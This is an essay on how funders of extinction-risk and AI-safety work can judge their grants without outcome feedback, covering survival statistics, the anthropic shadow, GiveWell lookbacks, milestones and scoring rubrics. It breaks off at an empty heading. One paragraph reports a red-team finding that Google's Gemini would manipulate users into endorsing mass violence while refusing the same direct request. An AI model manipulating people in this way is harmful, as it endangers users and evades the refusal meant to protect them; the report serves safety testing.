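# How to learn which interventions reduce extinction risk when no catastrophe is ever observed

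## Why funders never see whether extinction risk fell

Extinction risk is the chance that humanity dies out. Most people who work on it use the slightly wider notion of existential catastrophe, an event that kills all of humanity or permanently destroys its prospects. Possible causes include an asteroid, a supervolcano, nuclear war, an engineered pandemic and artificial intelligence (AI) that people can no longer control. For about twenty years, a small set of foundations and private donors has paid for work meant to make such events less likely. Much of the money now goes to AI, where it funds research on making AI systems safe, work on regulation, and courses that bring newcomers into the field.

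Funders normally learn from outcome feedback, which is information on whether an intervention achieved its goal. Work on extinction risk aims to prevent an event that has never happened, so the event's continued absence doesn't show whether the risk fell. Funders therefore rely on argument and on proxies, which are measurable stand-ins for the outcome, such as papers published or laws passed.

Coefficient Giving, an American grantmaker called Open Philanthropy until 2025, funds both malaria prevention and AI safety, so its grants illustrate the contrast. The Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026) reports that a grant Coefficient Giving made in August 2026 pays for mosquito nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. By its own count, the charity has funded about 474 million nets and protected 853 million people.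 A count of nets is a proxy too, but researchers can test whether nets save lives by randomly choosing which villages get them first and comparing deaths in the two groups. In *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*, Reid (2026) announced another $2 billion for malaria, based on the charity evaluator GiveWell's assessment of such evidence.

In the same month as the net grant, Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to AI safety and related work, but no one will ever produce a corresponding count of the extinctions averted.

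### Three obstacles

In *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, Campos and Schiff give three reasons it is hard to tell whether extinction risk fell: extinction is rare and can happen only once, it is irreversible, and if it never happens, nobody can say which intervention deserves the credit. They contrast this with the environmental movement, which can measure wildlife diversity, water quality and carbon dioxide emissions.

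Rarity matters because there is only one world to observe. In *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, NunoSempere (2026) rates randomised trials "impossible" here because no one can create several worlds and try a different strategy in each. A funder could instead run trials on an intermediate result, such as whether legislatures pass a safety law, but NunoSempere expects those samples to be too small as well. Fellowships are a partial exception, because a funder can pool several cohorts or compare applicants who just made the cut with those who just missed it.

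Irreversibility is a separate problem from rarity. Great earthquakes are also rare, but builders learn something from each one that they can apply before the next. After an extinction, nobody would be left to learn. Some other existential catastrophes, such as a permanent tyranny, would leave survivors who might work out what had gone wrong, but they would have no second chance to use what they learned.

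If the century ends well, a funder would still want to know what would have happened without the intervention. Nobody observes this counterfactual even for malaria, where no doctor can say whether a particular child would have died without a net. Malaria researchers can estimate the effect of nets by randomising who receives them and using the others as a comparison group, but funders trying to prevent extinction have only one world to observe and therefore no comparison group.

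Campos and Schiff describe a case that people in the field still argue about, Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI, which later released ChatGPT. Critics hold that the grant helped OpenAI succeed and so sped up a dangerous technology. Defenders answer that OpenAI would have raised the money elsewhere with little delay, and that the grant may have given Open Philanthropy a say in how the company handled safety. Both sides can accept every recorded fact about the grant and still disagree, because they differ over what would have happened without it. Lightcone Infrastructure, an organisation central to the same community, closed one of its core programmes over doubts about whether it did good or harm.

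### How much evidence a fall in risk would take

Suppose a programme lowers the yearly risk of extinction from 1% to 0.9%. These figures are only illustrative, but a cut of that size would be a great success, saving about eight million lives a year in expectation at today's population.

To detect it the way a drug trial detects an effect, a statistician would need two groups of worlds, one with the programme and one without, and would count the catastrophes in each. Convention asks for 5% significance (a programme with no effect looks as if it had one only one time in twenty) and 80% power (a programme that works as described passes the test four times in five). If p₁ and p₂ are the two yearly risks, each group needs roughly this many world-years:

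n = (1.96 + 0.842)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The numbers 1.96 and 0.842 are the points on the normal curve that correspond to the two conventions. The first bracket squared is 7.85, the second bracket is 0.0188, and the squared difference in the denominator is one millionth, so n is about 148,000. Over that span, the worlds without the programme would suffer about 1,480 catastrophes and those with it about 1,330. The counts have to be that large because chance alone typically shifts the difference between them by about fifty.

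The same calculation for children instead of worlds describes a feasible study, with 148,000 children given nets and 148,000 without, followed for a year. Real trials need rather more children because they hand out nets by village, and neighbours share the same mosquitoes. A study of worlds would be infeasible even for a stronger programme, since one that halved the risk from 1% to 0.5% would still require about 4,700 world-years in each group.

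A funder who observes only one world can still ask how far a run of safe years should shift belief about the risk. To find out, divide the probability of those years if the risk is low by their probability if it is high. Ten safe years have a probability of 0.991¹⁰, or 91.4%, if the annual risk is 0.9%, and 0.99¹⁰, or 90.4%, if it is 1%. They therefore favour the lower figure by a factor of about 1.01. Someone who began with 50% confidence in the lower figure would move to 50.3%, and would need nearly 3,000 safe years to reach odds of twenty to one. Even if the programme had eliminated the risk, a safe decade would favour that explanation over no change by a factor of only 1.11.

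Survival is much better evidence against very high risks, as the chances of getting through safely show.

| Constant yearly risk | Chance of 10 safe years | Chance of 100 safe years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9% | 91.4% | 40.5% |
| 1% | 90.4% | 36.6% |
| 5% | 59.9% | 0.6% |
| 10% | 34.9% | 0.003% |
| 25% | 5.6% | under one in a trillion |

Anyone who put the risk of extinction at 25% a year should have changed their mind after humanity survived a decade. Similarly, the 81 years since 1945 are strong evidence against a constant yearly risk above about 3.6% from all causes combined, because a higher risk would have given us less than a one-in-twenty chance of surviving this long.

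Much longer records give much tighter limits. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, start from the fact that *Homo sapiens* has lasted at least 200,000 years. If the yearly extinction rate is a constant μ, the probability of surviving t years is e^(−μt). At a rate of 6.9 in 100,000, the probability of surviving 200,000 years is about one in a million. They conclude that the yearly risk from natural causes is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 and probably below 1 in 87,000. If the record begins with the genus *Homo*, two million years ago, the risk is probably below 1 in 870,000.

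All this holds only for risks that have stayed constant or fallen. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues say their limit gives no guarantee about dangers our ancestors did not face, such as nuclear or biological warfare. AI is an even harder case because the systems change from year to year, and a safe year with one generation is weak evidence about the next.

### The anthropic shadow

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argued in *Anthropic Shadow* that people who estimate extinction risks from the record of past catastrophes will underestimate them. Nobody can find their own species' extinction in that record, so it leaves out the worst histories. The paper calls this missing part the anthropic shadow. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, had already made this point about disasters that would destroy the whole planet.

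The 2010 paper has a toy model with a single possible catastrophe, such as a supervolcanic eruption, which happens with probability P and which humanity survives with probability Q. Given that people exist today, the probability that an eruption lies in their past is PQ / (1 − P + PQ). With P at 0.5 and Q at 0.1, this is 0.05/0.55, or one in eleven. The true chance was one in two, 5.5 times as high. This ratio grows without limit as Q approaches zero, and Ćirković and colleagues concluded that for events certain to kill everyone "we should have no confidence in historically based probability estimates". They limited the claim to hazards that people estimate mainly from the Earth's own record, so it largely doesn't apply to asteroids, which astronomers can count through telescopes.

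Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts the algebra but rejects the conclusion. He compares the problem to a man who tosses a coin many times to learn its bias, and whose dog sometimes barks when the coin lands heads. The dog happens to stay silent during all the tosses. The man should still estimate the bias from the share of heads, because once he has counted them, the dog's silence gives him no further information about the coin. Heads represent eruptions, and a bark represents a fatal eruption.

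The remaining difference is that the man would have been there to hear the bark. So Thomas adds a Martian who would have survived the Earth's death and who studies the Earth's record from a safe distance. She can take the frequency of eruptions at face value. A human who knows the same history has the same evidence about eruptions, and being the human rather than the Martian has no bearing on how often volcanoes erupt.

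The toy numbers show where the original argument goes wrong. Suppose there has been one eruption in eleven periods, which people survived, and the chance of an eruption in each period is either 1 in 11 or 1 in 2. Having no fatal eruption is about 281 times more likely under the lower chance. Among histories without a fatal eruption, seeing only one eruption is about 3.9 times more likely under the higher chance, which is the effect that Ćirković and colleagues described. Dividing 281 by 3.9 shows that the full record favours the lower chance by a factor of about 72. One head in eleven coin tosses would favour a 1 in 11 chance of heads over a 1 in 2 chance by exactly the same factor.

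Snyder-Beattie and colleagues estimated how much this worry matters. They supposed that early humans had to pass some further step, such as language or writing, before anyone could study the past. If that step happens by chance at a constant rate, however low, correcting for it loosens their strictest limit on the extinction rate by a factor of only about 1.2. This is because, if the extinction rate were high, the few populations that survived to develop science would have done so early and would see only a short past. Survival loses its value as evidence only if science takes a fixed amount of time to develop, nearly as long as the whole record, which they find implausible. Thomas thinks even this correction is unnecessary, because humans surviving long enough to become scientists is itself evidence of a low extinction rate.

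Some people find this hard to reconcile with other reasoning about observers. In a forum discussion of *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, the blogger Scott Alexander asked how Thomas would treat the case of planets. Perhaps 99.9% of them cannot support life, yet people find themselves on one that does. If there are enough planets, observers were bound to appear somewhere, and living on a habitable one shows little about the rest. But this reasoning restores the anthropic shadow only if one assumes a great many inhabited worlds and also reasons as if one were a random draw from the observers who have reached the same point in their history. Because those are strong assumptions, the case against the shadow looks stronger.

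This disagreement makes almost no difference to the funder with the 1% programme, because ten years without a catastrophe would shift the odds by a factor of only 1.01 if Thomas is right, and possibly not at all if he is wrong.

### The money at stake

Funders are rapidly increasing these bets. In *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), Coefficient Giving's president, Emily Oehlsen, put its commitments to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding at $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expected more than $1 billion in 2026. The $352 million of August 2026 alone exceeds the $330 million that Campos and Schiff give for all the foundation's grants in the field up to 2023. One $160 million grant went to Resolution, a new organisation for research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend). Another grant, for $10 million, was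 approved twelve days after the first conversation. More money may follow. In *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (2026), Olson expects the stock-market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI to create the world's largest charitable organisations.

Oehlsen calls the dollar figures a proxy for how many opportunities her staff find exciting. They don't measure how much risk the money removes. NunoSempere's estimate for technical AI safety research runs from $1.8 million to $1.25 billion for each hundredth of a percentage point of existential risk, a nearly 700-fold range. It rests on a guess that the whole field has so far lowered the risk by between 0.01% and 2%. Taken at face value, $1 billion would reduce existential risk by more than five percentage points at the lower cost and by less than a hundredth of a point at the higher one. No observation to date shows which figure is closer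 to the truth.

Funders and evaluators have proposed six responses. One is to avoid such bets and pay only for work whose results come back in time to correct mistakes. Another keeps the larger aim but has funder and grantee agree in advance on milestones, which are observable steps between the grant and lower risk. Forecasters can estimate how probable a catastrophe would be with and without an intervention. Safety engineers would study near misses, smaller events that would have become disasters if one or a few more things had gone wrong. Evaluators of policy work start from a change that occurred, trace its causes, and test whether a programme was one of them. Some grantmakers would rely on informed judgement and back many projects that will probably fail, in the hope that a few succeed greatly.

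## The case for funding only what gives feedback

Some people would pay only for work with timely results. They argue that people get good at a task by finding out how their earlier attempts went, and that funders who never find out have no way to improve. They can argue this without thinking that extinction risk is small.

### When experience teaches

*The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) retells the story of an early twentieth-century New York doctor who was famous for diagnosing typhoid early by feeling patients' tongues. His predictions always came true because he didn't wash his hands between patients and so gave them typhoid. The paper calls such an environment wicked, meaning that feedback is poor, misleading or missing. In a kind environment, feedback is accurate and plentiful, and it links each outcome to the judgement that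 led to it.

Whether a learning environment is kind or wicked depends on how the setting in which someone learns compares with the setting in which they use what they learned. A manager who hires people by their test scores is in a kind environment if new applicants resemble the old ones, even if the test predicts performance imperfectly, because the errors are random. The environment is wicked if the manager has seen only how high scorers perform, because the firm turned everyone else away, or if the pool of applicants has changed without the manager noticing. A larger sample may not help in either wicked case, because the mismatch is systematic.

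Funders working on extinction risk can study only years that humanity survived, so they have no record of the outcome they most need to understand. Those who fund AI safety must also apply lessons from today's systems to later, different ones.

Kahneman and Klein (2009) reached a similar view from opposite starting points in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*. Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions in seconds, while Kahneman's research had shown how often intuition fails. They agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment must offer valid cues, which are signs with a stable relationship to what happens next, and the expert must have had the chance to learn those cues through long practice with rapid, clear feedback.

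Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Some could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood tests came back positive, although at first they couldn't explain how. Stock pickers fail the first condition, because the market price already reflects any public information that would help them. People can still develop skill when outcomes are uncertain. Poker players often lose with good bets, but they play enough hands to learn which bets are good. A grantmaker trying to prevent extinction never sees whether even one grant prevented a catastrophe.

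Grantmakers also can't rely on feeling sure. As a young man, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt that he came to know each one. Figures from the training school showed that his assessments predicted almost nothing, yet he went on feeling this just as strongly. Kahneman and Klein explain that confidence often depends on how coherent the information is, regardless of its quality.

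They also warn that people skilled at one task often feel equally sure about a related task at which they have no skill. A financial analyst may be good at judging a firm's prospects but bad at judging whether its shares are cheap. By the same reasoning, a grantmaker could be very good at picking researchers who will write important papers but unable to tell whether those papers make extinction less likely.

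### Claims that no result can correct

Kahneman and Klein were writing about intuition, so a funder might answer that the case for a grant rests on explicit argument instead. Other sceptics reply that arguments also need outside correction. *A Case Against Strong Longtermism*, an Effective Altruism Forum essay influenced by the critics Ben Chugg and Vaden Masrani, argues against the view that the best actions are those that most improve the far future. It calls that view "unfalsifiable", partly because nobody can test estimates of how large an existential risk is or how much a project reduces it. When results do come back, funders can drop what fails, improve what works and sometimes discover things nobody had imagined, and these gains compound.

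Suppose a funder spreads $10 million a year evenly over ten programmes. Two of them each save 100 lives a year and the other eight save none, for a total of 200. Suppose also that the first year's results reveal which two work, and that extra money for them would save lives at the same rate. If the funder then gives them the whole budget, it saves 1,000 lives a year, which brings the total over a decade to 9,200, compared with 2,000 without the results. A field with no feedback would have to start out 4.6 times as effective to match that total.

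Humanity's survival so far is good evidence against very high estimates of extinction risk, so the charge that claims about extinction can't be refuted is too strong. But we can't tell from survival whether a grant slightly changed the risk, so the charge holds for claims about what a particular grant achieved.

In *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion lives*, Masrani makes a more ambitious argument, which he takes from the philosopher Karl Popper. He argues that nobody can predict the course of history, because it depends on the growth of knowledge and nobody can know today what people will discover later. Max Daniel, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, had objected that climate scientists look many decades ahead and that forecasting AI is harder only in degree. Masrani replies that climate forecasts rest on physical laws, which hold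 always and everywhere, whereas AI forecasts extend trends, which can stop.

Nobody can foresee what people will discover, which is a good reason to distrust precise dates but a much weaker reason to oppose funding. Popper allowed predictions that certain developments will take place under certain conditions. The case for a safety grant usually rests on a prediction of this kind, that disaster becomes more likely if companies build more capable systems without better ways to control them. Being unable to foresee discoveries also means that nobody can be confident they will be safe.

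Schwitzgebel (2024), in *The Meta-Epistemic Objection to Longtermism*, asks whether people should reason about the very distant future at all. When he presented his doubts at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, several listeners seemed to think that people could discount their conclusions heavily for overconfidence and then act on the discounted version. Schwitzgebel favours not doing such reasoning at all.

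One of Schwitzgebel's objections is that such reasoning adds noise. Suppose the ordinary evidence favours action A, and you then consult a horoscope. If horoscopes are worthless, consulting one will either leave your choice unchanged or make it worse. Now suppose the horoscope has a minute amount of value and indicates that action B would save trillions of lives. Properly discounted, that is a trillionth of one life. This should almost never change the decision, but someone who has worked through the horoscope will struggle to give it so little weight. Schwitzgebel also worries about rationalisation, because people who already want to do B will welcome a calculation that supports it.

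He is criticising reasoning about effects a billion or more years away. Extinction this century would kill people alive now, so a funder can argue for preventing it without counting anyone born later. His objection therefore applies most directly to funders who justify a tiny reduction in risk by the enormous number of people who might live in the future. His worry about rationalisation applies more widely, because a grantmaker who has talked themselves into a bad project will never see an outcome that reveals the mistake.

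### What GiveWell learned by looking back

The sceptics can also cite evidence from a funder that checks its results. In 2025 GiveWell began publishing "lookbacks", which compare what it expected from a grant with what it believes two or three years later. It works on health programmes in poor countries, often backed by randomised trials, which might make their results fairly predictable.

GiveWell's *What We've Learned from Our First Lookbacks* (2025) covers two programmes in Nigeria. New Incentives pays small sums to parents and other carers who bring children to be vaccinated. It cost about $20 per child instead of the expected $40, and GiveWell nearly doubled its estimate of the deaths averted. Helen Keller Intl supports campaigns that give children vitamin A. GiveWell cut its estimate of the deaths averted by these campaigns by about four-fifths, because new data showed that fewer children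 lacked the vitamin and that more would have received it without the campaigns. GiveWell's webinar *Looking Back to Give Better* (2026) covers New Incentives again, along with three other programmes.

| Programme | What GiveWell expected | What it later estimated |
|---|---|---|
| Cash for vaccinations, Nigeria ($17 million) | 4,300 deaths averted | 7,900 |
| Vitamin A, Nigeria (first $5.5 million spent) | 2,200 deaths averted | 450 |
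| Chlorine dispensers, Kenya, Uganda and Malawi (about $65 million) | About half of people use them | About a sixth |
| Mosquito nets, Democratic Republic of the Congo | Child deaths fall by about 25% | Close to 25% |
| Advice to Tanzania's government on supplying a pneumonia drug | More clinics stock the drug | Share rose from about 50% to 90%, cause uncertain |

The dispensers release chlorine into drinking water, and for years the programme appeared to be on track. According to GiveWell's *Lookback* of September 2025, the charity Evidence Action was running about 53,000 of them, slightly more than planned. Its own monitoring found a usage rate of 56%, against a projected 55%. Then researchers on a separate study in Kenya found far lower use in some of the same villages. Evidence Action sent its own monitors and independent surveyors to 69 villages, and the comparison implied that Kenya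 had about 40% fewer users than the charity had believed. GiveWell still thought the whole grant would avert about 7,600 deaths, down from 9,000. Independent surveys in Uganda and Malawi then cut the estimated number of users to about a third of the original figure.

Julie Faller, a programme director at GiveWell, said that most of the gap came from staff not following the written procedure when they chose households and interpreted the chlorine tests. GiveWell's *Following the Data on Dispensers for Safe Water*, recorded in February 2026, explains why the organisation would not renew the grant in Uganda and Malawi, so the money can now go to something better.

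These five grants are not a random sample, since GiveWell chose the first two partly because they were large or important to its work. Still, GiveWell was wrong by a factor of two or more on three of the five, in a field with trials, surveys and fairly quick results. The sceptics can fairly ask how large the errors are in fields where funders have none of these.

The death figures come from models. Less than two weeks after publishing the first two reviews, GiveWell found a mistake in its New Incentives calculation and raised its estimate of the deaths averted by all $120 million it had directed there from about 27,000 to about 45,000. The correction did not draw on any new trial of the programme. For the nets, researchers did look at deaths. Because campaigns reached different provinces at different times, they could compare children born just before a campaign with children born just after.

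### Testing the earlier steps

Most of what GiveWell learned came from checking costs, need and use, without counting deaths. Defenders of work on extinction risk can say that their projects also have steps a funder can check, such as whether a legislature passed a safety bill or whether people who took an AI safety course went on to work in the field. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has suggested watching "signposts" of existential risk, such as the degree of international cooperation, and milestone schemes build on the same idea.

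Funding only work that gives feedback answers a good part of the sceptical case. If a bill fails in committee or nobody finishes a course, the funder finds out and can move the money. Grantmakers can also practise predicting these results, with the quick feedback that Kahneman and Klein say skilled intuition requires.

But success at the early steps is much weaker evidence than failure. The dispensers were in place and the official figures looked good, but most people weren't using the chlorine. GiveWell could also use earlier trials to roughly estimate how many deaths chlorinating water or vaccinating children averts, whereas no trial can show how much safety papers lower the chance of extinction. *A Case Against Strong Longtermism* argues similarly that nobody can confirm that one of Bostrom's signposts tracks the risk, or work out how much safer the world is when it changes. Testing the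 early steps can show that a project has failed, but it doesn't make it any clearer whether a completed project lowers the risk.

### The bet on what can be measured

A second reply is that the sceptics' own policy rests on an untested assumption. A funder who pays only for measurable work is assuming that the unmeasured work matters less, and no result from the measurable projects can test that. Hogarth's hiring manager made the same mistake by hiring only high scorers and never learning how the others would have done.

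GiveWell doesn't follow the strict rule. Tanzania's government already wanted to supply more of the pneumonia drug, so nobody knows how much the advice from the charity Results for Development added. Stocks of the drug rose faster than stocks of other medicines, which is some evidence that the advice helped. Adam Salisbury, who reviewed the grant, said at GiveWell's webinar that he would support one like it again and would closely examine its theory of change, the chain of causes that leads from the activity to the final aim. GiveWell's chief executive, Elie Hassenfeld, described the extra uncertainty as a trade-off for benefits that might outlast the grant.

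New Incentives averted deaths through vaccination for about $2,150 each. At that rate, Coefficient Giving's $352 million for AI safety and related work would avert about 160,000 deaths, although no vaccination programme could spend that much as effectively. Counting only the eight billion people alive today, and assuming the catastrophe would kill them all, the AI grants would avert as many expected deaths by lowering the risk by 0.002 percentage points. NunoSempere's most pessimistic cost estimate for technical safety research implies that the same money would lower it by nearly 0.003 points.

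So the AI grants do better even at the pessimistic end of the range, without counting benefits to distant generations. This is a serious problem for anyone who would fund only what gives feedback. The sceptics' best answer is that even the pessimistic estimate is a guess, and the true effect could be zero. It could even be negative, as critics of the OpenAI grant believe. A funder could support harmful work for decades without finding out, whereas GiveWell took about four years to discover that most people weren't using the chlorine.

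*A Case Against Strong Longtermism* itself recommends a less strict rule. It supports funding well-supported ways to reduce existential risk, refusing to fund highly speculative ones, and continuing to give to causes whose results people can see.

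## The case for milestones agreed in advance

Milestones suit funders who want to support work on extinction risk but don't want to fund it for ten years without evidence of progress. Before the grant starts, the funder and the grantee write down what should happen, and by when, if the project is working, and they later check whether it did.

### From activities to impact

Milestones come from a theory of change, so someone has to write that first. The usual method is to start with the final aim, ask what would have to happen just before it, and repeat until you reach something the grantee's staff can do themselves. Every step depends on an assumption, for example that legislators will vote differently after reading a briefing. Writing these assumptions down lets other people challenge them.

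Evaluators often put the chain into a table called a logic model, which sorts the steps into five standard stages. Here is one for a grant supporting a law that would require AI developers to submit their models to outside testing.

| Stage | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | What the project uses | $1 million and five staff |
| Activities | What the staff do | Write briefings, meet legislators |
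| Outputs | What the activities directly produce | Six briefings, 50 meetings |
| Outcomes | What other people then do differently | Legislators pass the law, a regulator enforces it, developers fix dangerous models |
| Impact | The change in the final aim | A lower chance of catastrophe |

The grantee's own staff can produce an output, but an outcome requires somebody else to act. Fifty meetings are an output, because the staff could hold all of them without changing any votes.

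In *AI governance work needs much better monitoring* (2026), Jack Lewars, who advises large donors, writes that projects very often offer activities and outputs instead of outcomes. One grantee's report emphasized its 20 policy recommendations. When questioned, the grantee said only a fifth had taken even partial effect. Lewars objects that the donor hadn't asked for this figure and so didn't get it. He doesn't call the result itself bad, since one in five may be respectable for policy work.

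Some outputs closely resemble outcomes. AI policy groups often help people into government jobs, and a commenter on Lewars's post suggested counting these placements. Lewars replied that a group should also show that the people it places can influence decisions. He recalled an organisation that reported a great success because someone it had placed had written the memo on an AI safety decision that went to the US National Security Council. The administration had ignored the memo and done the opposite about a week before the organisation reported this.

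### Four links to a safer model

Suppose the campaign for the testing law has a 0.3 chance of getting it passed. If it passes, there is a 0.5 chance that a regulator properly enforces it. If that happens, the tests have a 0.4 chance of finding a dangerous ability in a model before it does serious harm, and if they find one, there is a 0.5 chance that the developer fixes or withholds the model. The figures are invented, but each is a probability given that the earlier links have held, so it is legitimate to multiply them:

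0.3 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.03

The funder can update this figure as the links come good.

| What the funder knows | Chance that the whole chain holds |
|---|---|
| The campaign has started | 0.03 |
| The law has passed | 0.10 |
| The regulator enforces it | 0.20 |
| The tests have found the danger | 0.50 |

If the bill fails, the chance of success by this route drops to zero. If it passes, the chance more than triples, but only because passage is no longer in doubt. The funder has learned nothing about enforcement, the quality of the tests or how developers will respond. A pessimist might give those three steps a 20%, 20% and 25% chance of going well, and an optimist 80%, 70% and 80%. Once the law passes, the pessimist puts the chance of success at 1% and the optimist puts it at 45%. Both gave the bill a 30% chance of passing, so the vote is no evidence of which of them is right, or of whether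 the law might do harm.

The later links can easily fail. Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) explains that regulators have the authority to test advanced models but lack the means to test for the right risks or compare the results. The European Union's AI Office was due to gain binding powers over such models on August 2, 2026. Months earlier, Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on giving, was paying two nonprofits to develop the manipulation tests the office would need. In the United States, an order President Trump signed in June 2026 directs the government to evaluate models for cyber capabilities before release. A funder whose milestone was "government tests models before release" might count that order as a success, although it leaves manipulation untested.

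Founders Pledge also gives an example of the last two links holding. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, found that Google's Gemini model would manipulate users into endorsing mass violence, even though it refused the same request when made directly. After FAR.AI disclosed this, Google built its own tests for manipulation and cut Gemini's compliance on those topics by more than 50 percentage points. This is better evidence for testing than for the campaign, because Founders Pledge doesn't credit any law with the result. If developers often fix what outsiders find without a law requiring it, a testing law adds less than the 0.10 implies.

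### A probability on each target

Lewars wants funders and grantees to agree in writing on a few indicators before any money is paid. The grantee estimates the probability of meeting each one, and they score the list once a year, including the failures. In 2025 his firm, Ultra Philanthropy, drew up such a plan with a climate advocacy group that lobbies the US Congress.

| Target | Probability |
|---|---|
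| Protect loan subsidies and other funding at the Department of Energy | 25% |
| Protect tax credits for advanced geothermal and nuclear power until at least 2029 | 60% |
| Pass the PROVE IT Act, on emissions intensity, in the 2025–26 Congress | House 20%, Senate 30% |
| Pass a reworked carbon charge on imports in the 2027–28 Congress | House 20%, Senate 25% |
| Pass an Energy Act with meaningful regulatory reform in 2027 | House 15%, Senate 30% |
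| Pass such an act in 2029 instead | House 20%, Senate 30% |
| Pass a bipartisan bill on permits in the 2025–26 Congress | 65% |
| If that bill fails, lay the groundwork for one in the next Congress | 75%, if Democrats control the House |

Excluding the two fallbacks (the 2029 act and the groundwork), the remaining nine probabilities add up to 2.9, so the group expected to hit about three of the nine targets. Six misses would give a donor no reason to think the group had done badly, though without the probabilities they would look like failure.

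Lewars sees two further benefits in asking the staff who run a programme to put a percentage chance on each milestone. Fundraisers like to promise impressive milestones, and the percentages show the donor how likely those are. They also expose grantees who set easy targets. If a grantee gives every target a 95% chance, the donor should ask whether the targets are worth hitting. Lewars is happy for a funder to back work that succeeds one time in eight, as long as both sides knew the odds at the start.

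The climate plan is much better than a promise of 50 meetings, though some of its targets can be met without passing a law. A bill must pass both chambers to become law. By the group's own figures, the PROVE IT Act had at most a 20% chance of doing so, and only 6% if the two votes were independent. Yet passing the Senate alone would meet the target. "Groundwork" is also vague enough that people could disagree about whether it was achieved.

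One year's results are also a weak check on whether a grantee's probabilities are honest. Suppose a grantee gives each of five independent targets a 60% chance. If that is accurate, it will hit at most one only 9% of the time. If the true chance is 30%, it will do that badly 53% of the time. So a year that bad is a reason for suspicion, but a grantee this overconfident would avoid one nearly half the time. Political targets also aren't independent, since one election can make a grantee miss several at once.

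Lewars thinks the whole exercise should take a project about half a day. A commenter who had done such work inside an organisation disagreed, and said it usually takes longer even for one funder and becomes extremely time-consuming when several funders each negotiate their own indicators. Lewars answered that reporting on the climate plan would take less than ten minutes, because each answer is "passed" or "didn't pass". They seem to be estimating different tasks, since recording results is much quicker than agreeing on what to measure. Both thought funders should share indicators. Lewars, who runs an advisory firm that does this work, also advises anyone giving more than $1 million a year to hire a specialist or a firm like his.

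Lewars bases his claim that donors need help partly on *Legibility in the coming wave*, a survey by the Berlin think tank Future Matters. He reports that 13 of 22 major donors couldn't tell whether AI governance work achieves anything. The donors earn to give, meaning that they choose well-paid work so that they can donate more. Six of them worked at leading AI companies, and four of those six were among the 13.

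Future Matters attributes the problem to poor legibility. In *How not to fundraise from Anthropic staff*, Lewars defines legibility as how easily a funder can assess someone with tools the funder already trusts, such as a clean theory of change. He goes further than Future Matters by calling illegibility a choice donors make when they don't ask the right questions.

The survey is small, and Future Matters has a stake in the subject. It received $301,600 from Founders Pledge in 2026 to coordinate about 130 organisations working on AI policy and biosecurity. The finding is still believable, but it has two possible explanations. Governance groups may be achieving things that donors never hear about, in which case better reporting would help. Or donors may be unsure because nobody knows how much the groups achieve, in which case a yearly scorecard would do little to reduce that uncertainty.

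### Scoring the applications

Jason Green-Lowe wants funders to write down what they are looking for earlier, when they choose between applicants. He isn't neutral, because he ran the Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group that shut down in 2025 after the main AI safety funders turned it down. In an essay that year he argued, as the sceptics do, that these funders have no feedback loop, so even diligent grantmakers improve little with practice. They can count how often a paper on AI governance is cited, but citations are a poor guide to whether it made the world safer.

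Green-Lowe's remedy is a written scoring rubric, a list of criteria with a set number of points for each. He had spent five years refereeing grants for homelessness services in about 30 counties in the western United States, where programmes were scored this way and everyone could see the scores. A rehousing programme could earn up to eight points for providing as many apartments as it had pledged, three for enrolling clients in health insurance and two for helping them raise their incomes. When results couldn't be counted, independent judges rated the programme against a detailed description and the organisers averaged their ratings.

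Green-Lowe contrasts this with the letter in which Open Philanthropy rejected his own group. The letter mentioned doubts about the group's "political aptitudes" but didn't define that term or give a score. The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes smaller grants, does score applications, from −5 to +5, and funds those whose average passes a threshold. But its assessors have no common rules for what earns a given number, and Green-Lowe thinks they are only putting a number on a hunch. He gives Longview Philanthropy, another funder, some credit for attaching quantitative predictions to the grants it recommends.

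One grantmaker said that explicit targets would encourage grantees to maximize their scores. If funders gave points for meetings with Congress, groups would schedule hundreds of pointless meetings with junior staff. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop being useful once people aim at it.

Green-Lowe answers that funders can add points for the quality of the meetings, and keep adding criteria until the list comes reasonably close to what they want. Restaurants know in advance what food inspectors will check, he says, and nobody minds if they sweep the floor to please the inspector, because a clean floor makes the food safer. He also thinks few grantees would bother to game a five-page rubric for a million-dollar grant, although a billion-dollar grant would need stronger protection. The funder can also overrule the total score, as long as someone writes down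 why.

These are good answers to the worry about cheating. But the restaurant comparison works only because people already know what makes food safe. Nobody knows that much about what makes AI safe, and Green-Lowe's own complaint about governance papers depends on our not knowing. A grantee could honestly earn full marks for meetings, citations and draft bills without making a catastrophe any less likely, and we can't use a rubric to find out whether such measures track the risk at all.

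Fund managers gave Green-Lowe a different reason for relying on judgement. One had earlier suggested comparing all projects by how many "micro-dooms" (one-in-a-million chances of catastrophe) they avert per dollar, but he gave up on the idea because he came to think such estimates were too hard to get right. Green-Lowe replies that funders should at least be able to compare two grants by order of magnitude. Even that may be too hard, since NunoSempere's cost estimate for technical safety research spans nearly three orders of magnitude.

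A rubric would still be useful for more modest reasons. Applicants would know what to aim for, and outsiders could criticise the weights. A funder could also use Lewars's yearly scores to check whether the applications it rated highest went on to hit more of their milestones. If they didn't, the funder would know that its rubric, or its staff, couldn't identify the projects that would hit their milestones. The funders Green-Lowe describes don't seem to collect this feedback, which would cover part of their job.

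### Which goals are worth reaching

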